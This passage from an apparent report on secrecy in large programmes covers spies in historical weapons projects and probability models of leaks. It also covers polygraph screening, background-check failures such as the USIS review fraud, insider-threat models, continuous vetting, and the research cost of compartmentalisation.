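The system took away the freedom of a very large number of people. It also harmed the research, because Kurchatov could not discuss the stolen results openly and fear of execution discouraged the project's leaders from trying a better design than the American one.

Some problems appeared only decades later. The Soviet Union had kept its secrets partly by making it very hard for people in the closed cities to leave, and it had prepared no other way to keep them. The cities depended almost entirely on state money, so when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the 600,000 people who lived and worked there were suddenly in financial trouble. The United States worried that they might sell what they knew, and set up a programme to help them find other work.

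An open society could not copy this system without giving up much of its openness. The government would have to control where scientists lived, whom they wrote to and whether they could resign, and it would have to silence the press and the courts. It would also struggle to recruit, because the best researchers usually have other offers and can refuse a job whose conditions they find intolerable. Even in wartime, Groves could not get the Los Alamos scientists to join the army.

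### Comparing the cases

| Programme | Growth | How it chose staff | How it divided the work | What got out | When it found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | About 200 to 10,000 in five years | University contacts, later the armed services too | Strictly; perhaps 2 per cent handled finished reports | Decrypts, and the fact that Britain could break German ciphers | Suspicion in 1951, confession in 1964 |
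| American electronics | Spread across Army laboratories and contractors, with no single headcount | Job applications, with weak checks | By component, though manufacturing engineers saw whole weapons | Designs for radar, gun control, the proximity fuze and a jet fighter | 1950, though the FBI noticed party ties in 1941 |
| Peenemünde | A new site in 1937, later thousands of workers | German specialists and forced labourers | Labourers had no need to see designs, but they could see the site | The existence and location of the rocket work | Probably not until the 1943 raid; it never identified Mayer |
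| Soviet bomb project | About 50 to over 600,000 in eight years | State assignment, prisoners and German specialists | Closed cities and secret addresses | The sites and suppliers of the uranium work | The MVD tightened controls after German visitors went west |

Historians know about these four cases because somebody confessed, defected, broke a cipher or opened an archive, so any spy who was never discovered is missing. The cases are evidence of how secret programmes can lose their secrets, but they are too few and too unrepresentative to show how often it happens.

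Access depended more on a person's job than on their rank. Barr and Sarant were junior engineers, but they worked where the separate parts of a weapon were put together, and Cairncross worked where decrypted messages were turned into reports. Every compartmentalised programme needs some people in such positions, and they are the ones to check most carefully.

Warnings often failed to reach the people who could have used them. Western Electric did not know what the Signal Corps knew about Barr. MI5 knew about Taylor's family but apparently not about Taylor's connection to Bletchley. Such failures are more likely when a contractor or a separate security service is involved. Secrecy also makes them more likely, because fewer people know enough to see why a piece of information matters.

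Germany and the Soviet Union controlled their programmes harshly but still needed outsiders. Germany needed foreign labourers, the Soviet Union needed German chemists and a calcium factory, and both programmes leaked information through them. The Soviet Union did keep Western intelligence from learning how close it was to a bomb, while the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies. But Western analysts dismissed their best evidence, so it is unclear how much of the Soviet success was due to its security methods.

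## How does the risk rise with the number of people, and what can screening do about it?

Probability theory can show how the risk changes as a programme grows, and roughly how much each kind of protection helps, but only once somebody has guessed the rate of spying. The historical cases leave that rate unknown, and the theory cannot supply it.

### The chance of at least one spy

Suppose that each person has the same small probability $p$ of being a spy, regardless of who else is. All $n$ people are then innocent with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one spy is

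$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one person in 10,000 is a spy, the chance of having at least one is about 1 per cent for a staff of 100, 10 per cent for 1,000 and 63 per cent for 10,000. At first, ten times the staff means nearly ten times the risk. The chance then levels off near 100 per cent, but the expected number of spies, $np$, keeps rising. At the same rate, the 125,000 people on the Manhattan Project in June 1944 would be expected to include 12 or 13 spies.

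The blog post *The secret may be to keep fewer secrets* (The Noisy Channel, 2010) runs the same calculation backwards for leaks. A company of 20,000 has a 99 per cent chance of leaking if each employee has only about a 1 in 4,300 chance. At that rate, a company of 900 has less than a 20 per cent chance and a company of 90 has a 2 per cent chance.

The right value of $n$ is the number of people who ever get access, which can be much larger than the headcount. The Manhattan Project probably made nearly four times as many wartime hires as it had staff at its peak.

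The value of $p$ is much harder to estimate. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an analysis of how long government secrets last, uses publicly reported American cases to suggest a rate of about 1 spy per 100,000 cleared people, and warns that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. The known spies at Los Alamos imply a rate of one or two per thousand, at least a hundred times as high. For a programme of 1,000 people, the first rate gives a 1 per cent chance of a spy and the second at least 63 per cent. The formula is useful for comparing programmes of different sizes, but it gives little information about the absolute risk to any one of them.

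It also assumes that $p$ is the same for everyone and stays fixed as the programme grows. Both assumptions fail when foreign states target the programme, because an intelligence service chooses whom to approach and tries harder when the secrets are worth more. Suppose it can make 20 approaches a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of success. It then has a 33 per cent chance of recruiting at least one person that year, whether the company employs 1,000 people or 10,000. Growth still helps the service, because it can pick the people most likely to agree from a larger group. The Noisy Channel gives another reason for $p$ to rise with size: people in large organisations feel less stake in the organisation's success, and hiring standards are hard to maintain.

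Spies sometimes recruit other spies, as Julius Rosenberg recruited his friends and his brother-in-law, so one person's spying is not independent of another's. If spies always came in pairs, a programme of 10,000 people with one spy on average would have a 39 per cent chance of containing any, rather than the 63 per cent it would have if spies were independent, but it would have at least two if it had any.

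### What dividing access achieves

Compartmentalisation works differently against careless talk and against espionage. Careless talk between colleagues depends on how many pairs of people can talk to each other, and $n$ people form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Some models, such as one in Steele's *Models for Managing Secrets* (1989), therefore assume that the risk rises as the square of the number of people who know. A group of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, while ten isolated groups of 100 contain 49,500 in total, so splitting the programme this way cuts the opportunities for an outsider to overhear something by about nine tenths. The real reduction is probably smaller because, as *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* points out, one person may deal with a few hundred colleagues at most.

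A spy can act alone, so dividing a programme does not change the chance that it contains one, but it does change how much the spy can take. If $m$ people can reach a given secret, and each has a probability $p$ of being a spy, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is $1-(1-p)^m$. If all the secrets are equally valuable and a spy takes everything within reach, the programme should expect to lose this same share of its secrets.

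The table applies this to a programme of 10,000 people. One in 10,000 is a spy in every row except the last, which uses a higher rate.

| Who can reach what | Chance of at least one spy | Expected share of secrets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can reach everything | 63% | 63% |
| 10 groups of 1,000, each with its own secrets | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 groups of 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100 groups of 99, plus 100 people who can reach everything | 63% | 2.0% |
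| The same, but 1 in 100 of those with full access is a spy | 86% | 64% |

Dividing the staff into 100 groups cuts the expected loss from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Giving 100 people full access doubles the loss to 2 per cent, even if they are no more likely than anyone else to be spies. If a foreign service targets them and 1 in 100 of them becomes a spy, the benefit of dividing the staff disappears, although 99 per cent of the staff still work under strict limits. That rate is plausible, because the known cases imply about the same rate among the few hundred people with broad knowledge of the wartime atomic work.

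Real secrets differ in value and do not divide so neatly. The table overstates the loss if a spy in one group gets only fragments that make little sense alone, and understates it if the spy gets the one idea that matters most. Managers also grant exceptions over time, and each one raises $m$. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know*, a guide for people with clearances, attributes much of the damage in several espionage cases to failures to apply the need-to-know rule.

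### Grimes's model of how long a secret lasts

The headcount formula has no time in it, but a secret shared for ten years has more chances to get out than one shared for a month. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model with time in it to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model, $p$ is the probability that one person exposes the secret in a given year. If $N$ people know it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is $\phi=1-(1-p)^N$. He treats leaks as random events that occur at the rate $\phi$, so the chance that the secret has come out after $t$ years is

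$$L(t)=1-e^{-t\phi}$$

Grimes estimated $p$ from three American scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for $p$.

| Scandal | People he counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
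| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, so that any error would favour the conspirators. At that rate, no more than 2,531 people can share a secret for five years if the chance of exposure is to stay below 5 per cent. The limit falls to 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century.

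Within days of publication a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the formula is valid only if $N$ never changes. Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as their members die, and his graphs showed the chance that the secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. In a published *Correction* (2016), he replaced $t\phi$ with the sum of the yearly risks as the group changes:

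$$L(t)=1-e^{-\int_0^t \phi(s)\,ds}$$

The correction did not change his main results, because they assumed a constant number of people, but it matters for a growing programme. For a programme that doubles every year from 1,000 people to 8,000, the original formula gives a 9 per cent chance of exposure over the three years, because it treats the programme as if it had employed 8,000 people throughout. The corrected formula gives 4 per cent.

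The corrected model still has another flaw. Because $\phi$ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the model never gives more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, even for a secret that a million people know. Applying the headcount formula directly to a million people at Grimes's rate gives 98 per cent. For a few thousand people, the two calculations give nearly the same result.

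The estimate of $p$ is a bigger weakness. It rests on three cases, and the highest figure is 60 times the lowest. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did, so the true rate could be much lower. Hagen (2022) makes this objection and several others in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. Grimes counted whole institutions, although far fewer people may have known the secret. If only 300 people at the National Security Agency (NSA) knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a rate 100 times higher. Grimes also counted the Tuskegee deception from 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment, though it began in 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers that estimate to about 2.6 in a million. A leak also does not always expose a secret. An AT&T technician alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until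 Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

These errors bias the results in different directions, and Grimes acknowledged some of them himself. His broad conclusion that more people and more years make exposure more likely still holds, but his figures for how many people can safely share a secret are unreliable.

Grimes's model is an even poorer guide to espionage, because all three of his sources wanted the public to know, whereas a spy wants nobody to find out. For the same reason, a long public silence is little evidence that a programme has no spies. Assuming 10,000 people knew Bletchley Park's secret, Grimes's rate gives a 70 per cent chance of public exposure within thirty years. Hardly any of them talked publicly in that time, yet John Cairncross passed decrypts to the Soviet Union during the war.

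### Why most people who fail a test are innocent

If a programme is likely to hire a spy sooner or later, it will want a test to find them. The difficulty is that spies are rare, so even a good test mostly flags innocent people. Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the share of spies whom the test detects and $f$ the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged person is a spy:

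$$P(\text{spy}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{db}{db+f(1-b)}$$

Among 10,000 staff with one spy per thousand, a test that detects 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 8 of the 10 spies and about 500 of the 9,990 innocent people. Only 1.6 per cent of those flagged, or one in 63, would be spies.

The same test would work well in a criminal investigation. If half the people tested were guilty, 94 per cent of those flagged would be guilty. A test's good record with suspects is therefore no reason to trust it for screening staff. For even half of the flagged employees to be spies, the test would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 1,250, instead of one in 20, while still detecting as many spies.

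The best-known application of this reasoning is to the polygraph, or lie detector, which measures heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which the report says is better than real polygraph screening is likely to achieve. An examiner can set the threshold for failing the test low to catch most of the spies, or high to fail fewer innocent employees.

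| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first setting, investigators would have to look for 8 spies among 1,606 people. At the second, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. That accuracy figure is misleading, because passing everyone would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

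The National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on. The evidence was also weaker than the table implies, because all 57 studies the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the person knows exactly what they are lying about. Screening questions are vaguer, and a trained spy may know how to control the responses the machine measures. The council did think the test might deter some people and prompt others to confess.

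Agencies seem to have preferred the second kind of threshold. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, only 3 per cent of people gave a significant response or disclosed something of substance. The council worried that officials then treated a pass as proof of innocence. At the table's second setting, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, which is hardly better than the 10 in 10,000 before the test. A harsher threshold causes problems of its own. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in practice suspended the officers concerned, sometimes for years, and badly damaged morale.

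### Making better use of imperfect checks

Doctors face the same problem with rare diseases, and often deal with it by giving many people a cheap test, then giving a more accurate and expensive one to those who test positive. If a programme follows the 5 per cent test above with a full investigation that recognises 80 per cent of the spies who were flagged and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of the flagged innocent people as spies, it investigates about 508 people instead of 10,000. It ends up suspecting about six spies and five innocent people. More than half of its final suspects are spies, but it has caught only 64 per cent of all the spies in the programme.

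This works only if the second check is accurate and does not repeat the mistakes of the first. A spy with a clean past may pass both a records search and an interview about those records. The National Research Council found no available test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as the second stage, and no serious studies of combining several tests. In practice the second stage is a detailed investigation, which is slow and can fail, as it did when MI5 watched Klaus Fuchs for months in 1947. A failed first check is therefore a good reason to investigate someone further, but not to dismiss them.

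The most burdensome checks make most sense for the people with the widest access. Two official American reviews, the Webster and Hamre commissions, recommended polygraph screening only for those who could do the most harm or see the most sensitive information. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives, but a positive result becomes more trustworthy only if the smaller group contains a higher proportion of spies, which is plausible when foreign services concentrate on it. If one of the 100 people with full access in the earlier example were a spy, the 5 per cent test would flag about six people. Each would have a 14 per cent chance of being a spy, compared with 1.6 per cent for someone flagged when the whole staff is tested. A mistake about one of these people also does more damage, because they are often the hardest to replace. It does less damage if the check takes place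 before they have been trained and given access.

Screening still misses some spies, so a programme also needs measures that work after it has hired one. In the undivided programme of 10,000, removing 80 per cent of the spies would cut the expected loss from 63 per cent to 18 per cent. Dividing the staff into ten groups without screening would cut it to 9.5 per cent, and doing both would cut it to 2 per cent. Division also works without anyone knowing who the spies are. The number of secrets matters too, and The Noisy Channel recommends keeping fewer, partly because staff stop taking a "secret" label seriously when it is on everything.

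For the few who need wide access, a programme can require two people to approve any copying of the most valuable material. If 1 in 100 of these people is a spy and the second person is chosen at random, the chance that both are spies is about 1 in 10,000. The rule offers much less protection if a spy can choose the second person or has already recruited a partner.

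## How well have background checks and warning signs worked in practice?

Most of the Americans caught spying since 1947 had passed a background check before they began. The best evidence comes from a database of publicly known cases, kept by a research centre that the Defense Department founded in 1986 after the capture of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. Herbig (2017) used the database in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* to study 209 people who committed espionage or related offences.

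Of these, 186 committed what she calls classic espionage, meaning they passed national security information to a foreign government or tried to. The rest were mostly leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws. Of the 186 people in the espionage group, 134 (72 per cent) held a clearance when they began. Another 10 exploited a former clearance, and 20 relied on an accomplice with access. Only 13 started with none of these, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

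The high share of cleared people among the spies in the database is weaker evidence against vetting than it looks. People without clearances have few secrets to pass on, so cleared people would make up most of the spies even if vetting kept out nearly everyone dangerous. The database also omits most of the people whom investigators turned away. It does include Glenn Shriver, an American graduate whom Chinese intelligence officers paid $70,000 to seek work at the State Department and the CIA. He failed the State Department's examination twice. The authorities arrested him in 2010, near the end of the CIA's hiring process, for lying about his foreign contacts, and he never saw a classified document.

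Vetting did not stop Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on the country. A fellow graduate student recruited her for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s, and the two women travelled secretly to Cuba, where their training included practice polygraph tests.

Benjamin Bishop is more typical, because he began leaking secrets long after he was cleared. A retired Army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, he was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese student at a conference in 2011. They began an affair, which no earlier check could have found, and he told her about nuclear war plans and missile defences. He had to report his foreign contacts, so he put her on the form but changed her first name to a man's.

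Of the 207 spies whom Herbig could classify, 120 (58 per cent) volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. A foreign service can approach only so many people a year, but the number of potential volunteers grows with a programme's workforce. Volunteering is dangerous for the spy, because the FBI watches embassies and runs sting operations. Among those who began in 1990 or later, the authorities intercepted 28 per cent before they had passed anything on.

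Herbig also found that the share of people who spied for at least five years fell from 37 per cent of those who began before 1980 to 18 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. She calls this heartening, but the recent figure is probably too low because it leaves out anyone who began in, say, 2005 and was still undetected in 2015.

### Why people spy

Intelligence officers traditionally sort spies' motives into money, ideology, coercion and ego, or MICE for short. Herbig used a longer list. The table shows how many people had each main motive, by the period in which they began spying.

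| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties (putting another country or cause first) | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (helping or pleasing someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the most common main motive in every period, but after 1990 divided loyalties were a close second. Part of that change reflects more prosecutions of unregistered foreign agents and export offenders, whom Herbig also counts, rather than a change in spies' motives.

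MICE does not fit these cases very well. Coercion was nobody's main motive after 1979. Disgruntlement and ingratiation together account for a quarter of the most recent group, and MICE has no letter for either, though a grievance might count as ego. Motives are also usually mixed. The share of people with more than one rose from 35 per cent in the first period to 67 per cent in the last. Ego was the main motive for only two people but played some part in 27 cases. Herbig's coders had to rank motives from published accounts, which often relied on what spies said after their arrest, so the ranking is partly guesswork.

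The motives are of limited use for vetting because most of them are ordinary. A third of the 209 reportedly had trouble with debt in the months before they began spying. A credit check can find debt, but not resentment of a manager or devotion to a friend. Spying was also a poor way to get out of debt, since 68 per cent of the most recent group received no payment.

### Vetting at high volume after 2001

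After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies and their contractors hired quickly. By October 2013 about 5.1 million people held a clearance or were eligible for one. Contractors made up 21 per cent of the spies who began in 1990 or later, up from 11 per cent in the 1980s. Herbig thinks the share probably rose because more contractors had clearances, so the rise is not evidence that contractors were less loyal than civil servants.

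The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran most federal background checks, handled about 2.2 million a year and hired private companies to do much of the fieldwork. The largest was US Investigations Services (USIS). OPM paid USIS $95 to $2,500 per case, with most of the money due as soon as the company marked the case as finished. A USIS reviewer was supposed to check every investigator's report before that happened.

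The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleged that the company skipped some or all of this review in at least 665,000 cases between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 per cent of its total. Managers set revenue targets, and when the reviewers fell behind, a supervisor used software to mark the remaining reports as reviewed, starting with the simplest. Employees called this "dumping" or "flushing", and after one busy day the supervisor told his superiors that he had "flushed everything".

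In April 2011 OPM noticed that USIS had marked many reports as reviewed although no reviewer had opened them. The company blamed software faults and carried on, pausing only when auditors visited. It also had a separate contract to do the final review of finished cases for OPM, including some of its own. According to the complaint, it used this role to work out which cases government staff were likely to examine, and avoided submitting those unreviewed. OPM paid it nearly $12 million in bonuses for 2008 to 2010, partly for finishing on time.

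The complaint was about missing reviews. Investigators had still carried out interviews and record checks, and OPM's own staff reviewed some of the cases. Nobody knows how many unsuitable people got a clearance as a result of the missing reviews. USIS and its parent company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them, and the Justice Department noted that there had been no finding of liability. But the incentives were plainly bad, because OPM paid mainly by the case and could easily count finished cases but not judge their quality.

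OPM stopped using USIS, its largest supplier of investigators, in September 2014. The backlog of unfinished investigations grew to about 725,000 in the spring of 2018, then fell to about 200,000 by early 2020. Agencies let many people start work on interim clearances while they waited, after a quicker check of records. This kept projects moving, but longer delays meant that somebody who would fail the full investigation could keep their access for longer.

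### Snowden, Manning and Teixeira

The three best-known security failures of this period were leaks, and none of the leakers was working for a foreign state. Their cases still tested the checks meant to stop spies.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of documents about its surveillance programmes in 2013. The background check company USIS had been involved in an investigation of him in 2011, according to CBS News' *Snowden background check company accused of defrauding gov't*. The fraud complaint against USIS does not mention him, and even a careful investigation might have cleared him, because objections like his to the agency's work are hard to discover from police and credit records. As a systems administrator, he could also reach far more information than an ordinary analyst could. The NSA responded by requiring two people for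 some of the tasks that administrators had done alone.

The Army had many warnings about Chelsea Manning, an intelligence analyst in Iraq who sent hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Shaw and Sellers report in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* that the Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to send her abroad. She had also been reprimanded for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube. After a violent episode, the Army demoted her and took away her weapon but left her with access to classified systems. By then she had sent WikiLeaks most of the material, so acting on the earlier warnings would have done more good than revoking her access at that point.

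Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old airman who maintained computer systems in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted classified documents for his friends on Discord, an online chat service, until his arrest in April 2023. His school had suspended him over remarks about weapons, and the local police had therefore refused him a gun licence, but he still got a Top Secret clearance. The Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit knew he was looking at intelligence he did not need, and that a few held back the details because they feared security officials would overreact.

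A better background check might have kept out Teixeira and Manning, but it probably would not have stopped Snowden. Narrower access would have limited the damage in all three cases. Teixeira's job, for example, was to keep the computers running, which did not require him to read what was on them.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers use Manning's case to illustrate a general model of how an employee becomes a danger. It has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order:

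1. **Predispositions**: the person arrives with a vulnerability, such as a drinking problem, a record of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group.
2. **Stress**: something puts pressure on it, such as a divorce, debt or a bad performance review.
3. **Concerning behaviour**: colleagues notice arguments, absences, security violations or unreported travel.
4. **A poor response**: managers do nothing, or react in a way that makes the grievance worse.

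The risk rises as these accumulate. Very few employees experience all four, and a good response can still take someone off the path. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says that since 2015 the model has often featured in discussions of insider acts and how to detect them.

In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92 per cent of insiders had been through at least one bad experience at work before they gave information to a foreign government. In another study, 20 of 24 convicted spies had difficulties with alcohol.

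The fourth element is the most useful addition because it is the one managers control. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him, with good grounds, for monitoring executives' messages. Security staff were rude to him and humiliated him during the dismissal, and several years later he hacked into the company's systems, giving that treatment as his reason.

### Why organisations miss obvious warnings

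In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) draw lessons for the managers of nuclear sites from failures in many kinds of organisation. They warn against assuming that background checks will solve the problem, or that colleagues will report even glaring signs of trouble.

A clear example of ignored warning signs is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. For years he had openly defended suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors. But removing an officer was slow and laborious, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. He was also about to transfer from Walter Reed, the Army hospital in Washington, so his superiors there could leave the problem to others. All his formal evaluations were positive, and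 the Army kept the more detailed files locally and destroyed them whenever an officer moved.

Meanwhile, a counterterrorism task force in San Diego had found emails between Hasan and a known extremist. It wanted an investigation, but the case belonged to the Washington office, and each office thought the other was monitoring the correspondence. An official in Washington read Hasan's favourable evaluations, decided that the emails were research and did not tell his superiors. Each of these people had an understandable reason for doing little, but as a result nobody had all the information about Hasan.

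Robert Hanssen knew how the FBI looked for spies because he worked in its counterintelligence division while spying for Moscow. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation, changed how he contacted the Russians when he felt in danger, and avoided jobs that required a polygraph test. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need the closest monitoring. His case also shows a limit of any system based on warning signs, since a skilled spy can learn the signs and avoid showing them, much as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos by carefully following the security rules.

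### Signs that innocent people share

The main objection to warning signs is that many loyal people show them too. Almost everyone who stays in a job for several years has a bad review, a stressful period or a quarrel with a colleague, so it means little that 92 per cent of a group of spies did. To judge whether a sign is useful, researchers need to compare spies with similar employees who never betrayed anyone, and the figures from Herbig and from Shaw and Sellers have no such comparison group. Even a sign three times as common among spies as among other staff would usually point to an innocent person, because spies are so rare.

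The signs also look clearer afterwards. Investigators who know that Manning leaked documents can search her whole life for clues, while her supervisors had to compare her with many other unhappy soldiers. Shaw and Sellers accept this, writing that the science is "in its infancy" and that its ability to predict harmful acts is not well established. Some of the predispositions they list are also unfair. Their table for Manning includes a diagnosis of gender identity disorder, which does not help predict whether someone will leak documents.

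People can stop responding to warnings when there are too many of them. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2012 break-in at Y-12, an Oak Ridge plant that stores highly enriched uranium. Three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four layers of fencing and set off several alarms. No guard came until they had spent some time hammering on the wall of the storage building. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them.

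Warning signs still have some value, but their limits affect what a manager should do about them. Offering help to an employee in debt does little harm if the employee is loyal, and may remove a reason to spy. Temporarily limiting access after a violent outburst is reasonable whatever the person's intentions. Dismissing somebody over a few common signs is much harder to justify, and by Shaw and Sellers's own account it could create the threat it was meant to prevent. Colleagues may also report more if they expect a measured response, since some members of Teixeira's unit kept quiet because they feared an overreaction.

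### Continuous vetting

Until recently, investigators re-examined people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. Of the 48 people in Herbig's most recent group who passed on information, 36 spied for less than five years, so some could have started and stopped between two investigations.

Under continuous vetting, computers check criminal, financial, travel and other records throughout a person's employment. A new arrest or a large unexplained payment produces an alert, and an official decides whether it matters. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which took over most federal background investigations in 2019, had enrolled the Defense Department's cleared workforce in the system by late 2021.

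Continuous vetting should help most in catching people who spy for money, which is the most common motive and leaves records. About a fifth of the 209 spies Herbig studied showed unexplained wealth while they were spying. Continuous vetting would have had less chance of catching Bishop, whose affair left no obvious trace in official records, or Snowden, whose motive was political. It can also produce false alarms throughout a career instead of once every few years.

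Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system handles those alerts. Contractors complained about it in 2026 and asked for figures, and DCSA was gathering more information on how it manages and resolves alerts (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The most useful figures would be how many alerts lead to action and how long innocent people wait for a decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was also pressing the Director of National Intelligence to carry out its priority recommendations on vetting (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

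DCSA says that initial checks are getting much faster. An official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that AI makes "little tiny decisions" and then passes the results to a human. That would be a dramatic improvement, but USIS showed that speed is not enough. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 250 prospective employees of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were still waiting for clearance while the agency tried to rebuild its workforce after cuts.

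Warning signs also don't help if nobody acts on them. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's report that dozens of staff at US Citizenship and Immigration Services kept sensitive posts after security concerns had come up. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the agency, rejected the suggestion that the staff had worked for years without proper vetting.

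## What does secrecy cost the research?

Limiting what each person may know slows research somewhat, since researchers often make progress by hearing what others have found. The builders of the atomic bomb argued throughout the war about how much the restrictions slowed their work.

### The wartime dispute

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who became the best-known critic of compartmentalisation, had been one of the first to ask for secrecy. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous nuclear results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In 1939 he tried to arrange this for uranium fission, as Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*. Journals would hold back papers on the subject, while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged the manuscripts. Szilard wanted physicists inside the group to talk freely, whereas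 the compartmentalisation he later fought also restricted discussion among insiders.

Edward Condon, a prominent American physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month. He said the security policy had a morbidly depressing effect on him and that working under it was like doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back", according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Others wanted looser rules. In December 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested exempting more of the responsible people from them. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried in June 1943 that the limits on exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too tight.

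British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought the Americans had already divided the work too much to be efficient. They also found that their hosts used the need-to-know policy as an excuse to withhold information from Britain. Anyone who would rather not share information can cite such a policy as a respectable reason to refuse.

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" and said it also improved efficiency "by making our people stick to their knitting". He argued that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy curiosity. His main exception was Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had won free discussion within the site.

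By early 1944 most of the staff had accepted the policy. In September 1945 the physicist James Franck said that the Army officers had been unrelenting, as they had needed to be, but that the policy had wasted talent and lost the project time, which he called a "stiff price."

Groves was probably right about most of his workforce. A construction worker or a machine operator could usually do the job without knowing what the next building was for. His argument is weaker for people trying to solve new problems, because they often cannot tell in advance whose results they need.

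### Did it delay the bomb by eighteen months?

After the war, Szilard told a congressional committee that compartmentalisation had stopped American scientists from realising they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said.

In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a memorandum for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, Szilard (1944) argued that secrecy had kept him and Enrico Fermi from realising that separating uranium isotopes would make a small bomb possible. They were studying fission at Columbia University and had made the relevant nuclear measurements. Harold Urey was studying isotope separation there, but from autumn 1940 the rules prohibited free discussion between such groups. The American government learned that a small bomb was possible in the middle of 1941 from Britain, where a handful of physicists had been free to discuss both subjects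 together.

This account of how a divided programme can miss an idea is believable, but the dates do not support eighteen months, because less than a year passed between the ban and the British message. In March 1939, Niels Bohr and John Wheeler identified uranium-235 as the isotope that fissions. The Americans could discuss this freely for about a year and a half, but they did not conclude that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reached that conclusion in spring 1940, according to Weart, when the Americans could still talk to one another. Without the ban, the Americans might have reached it some months before the British told them, or they might not have.

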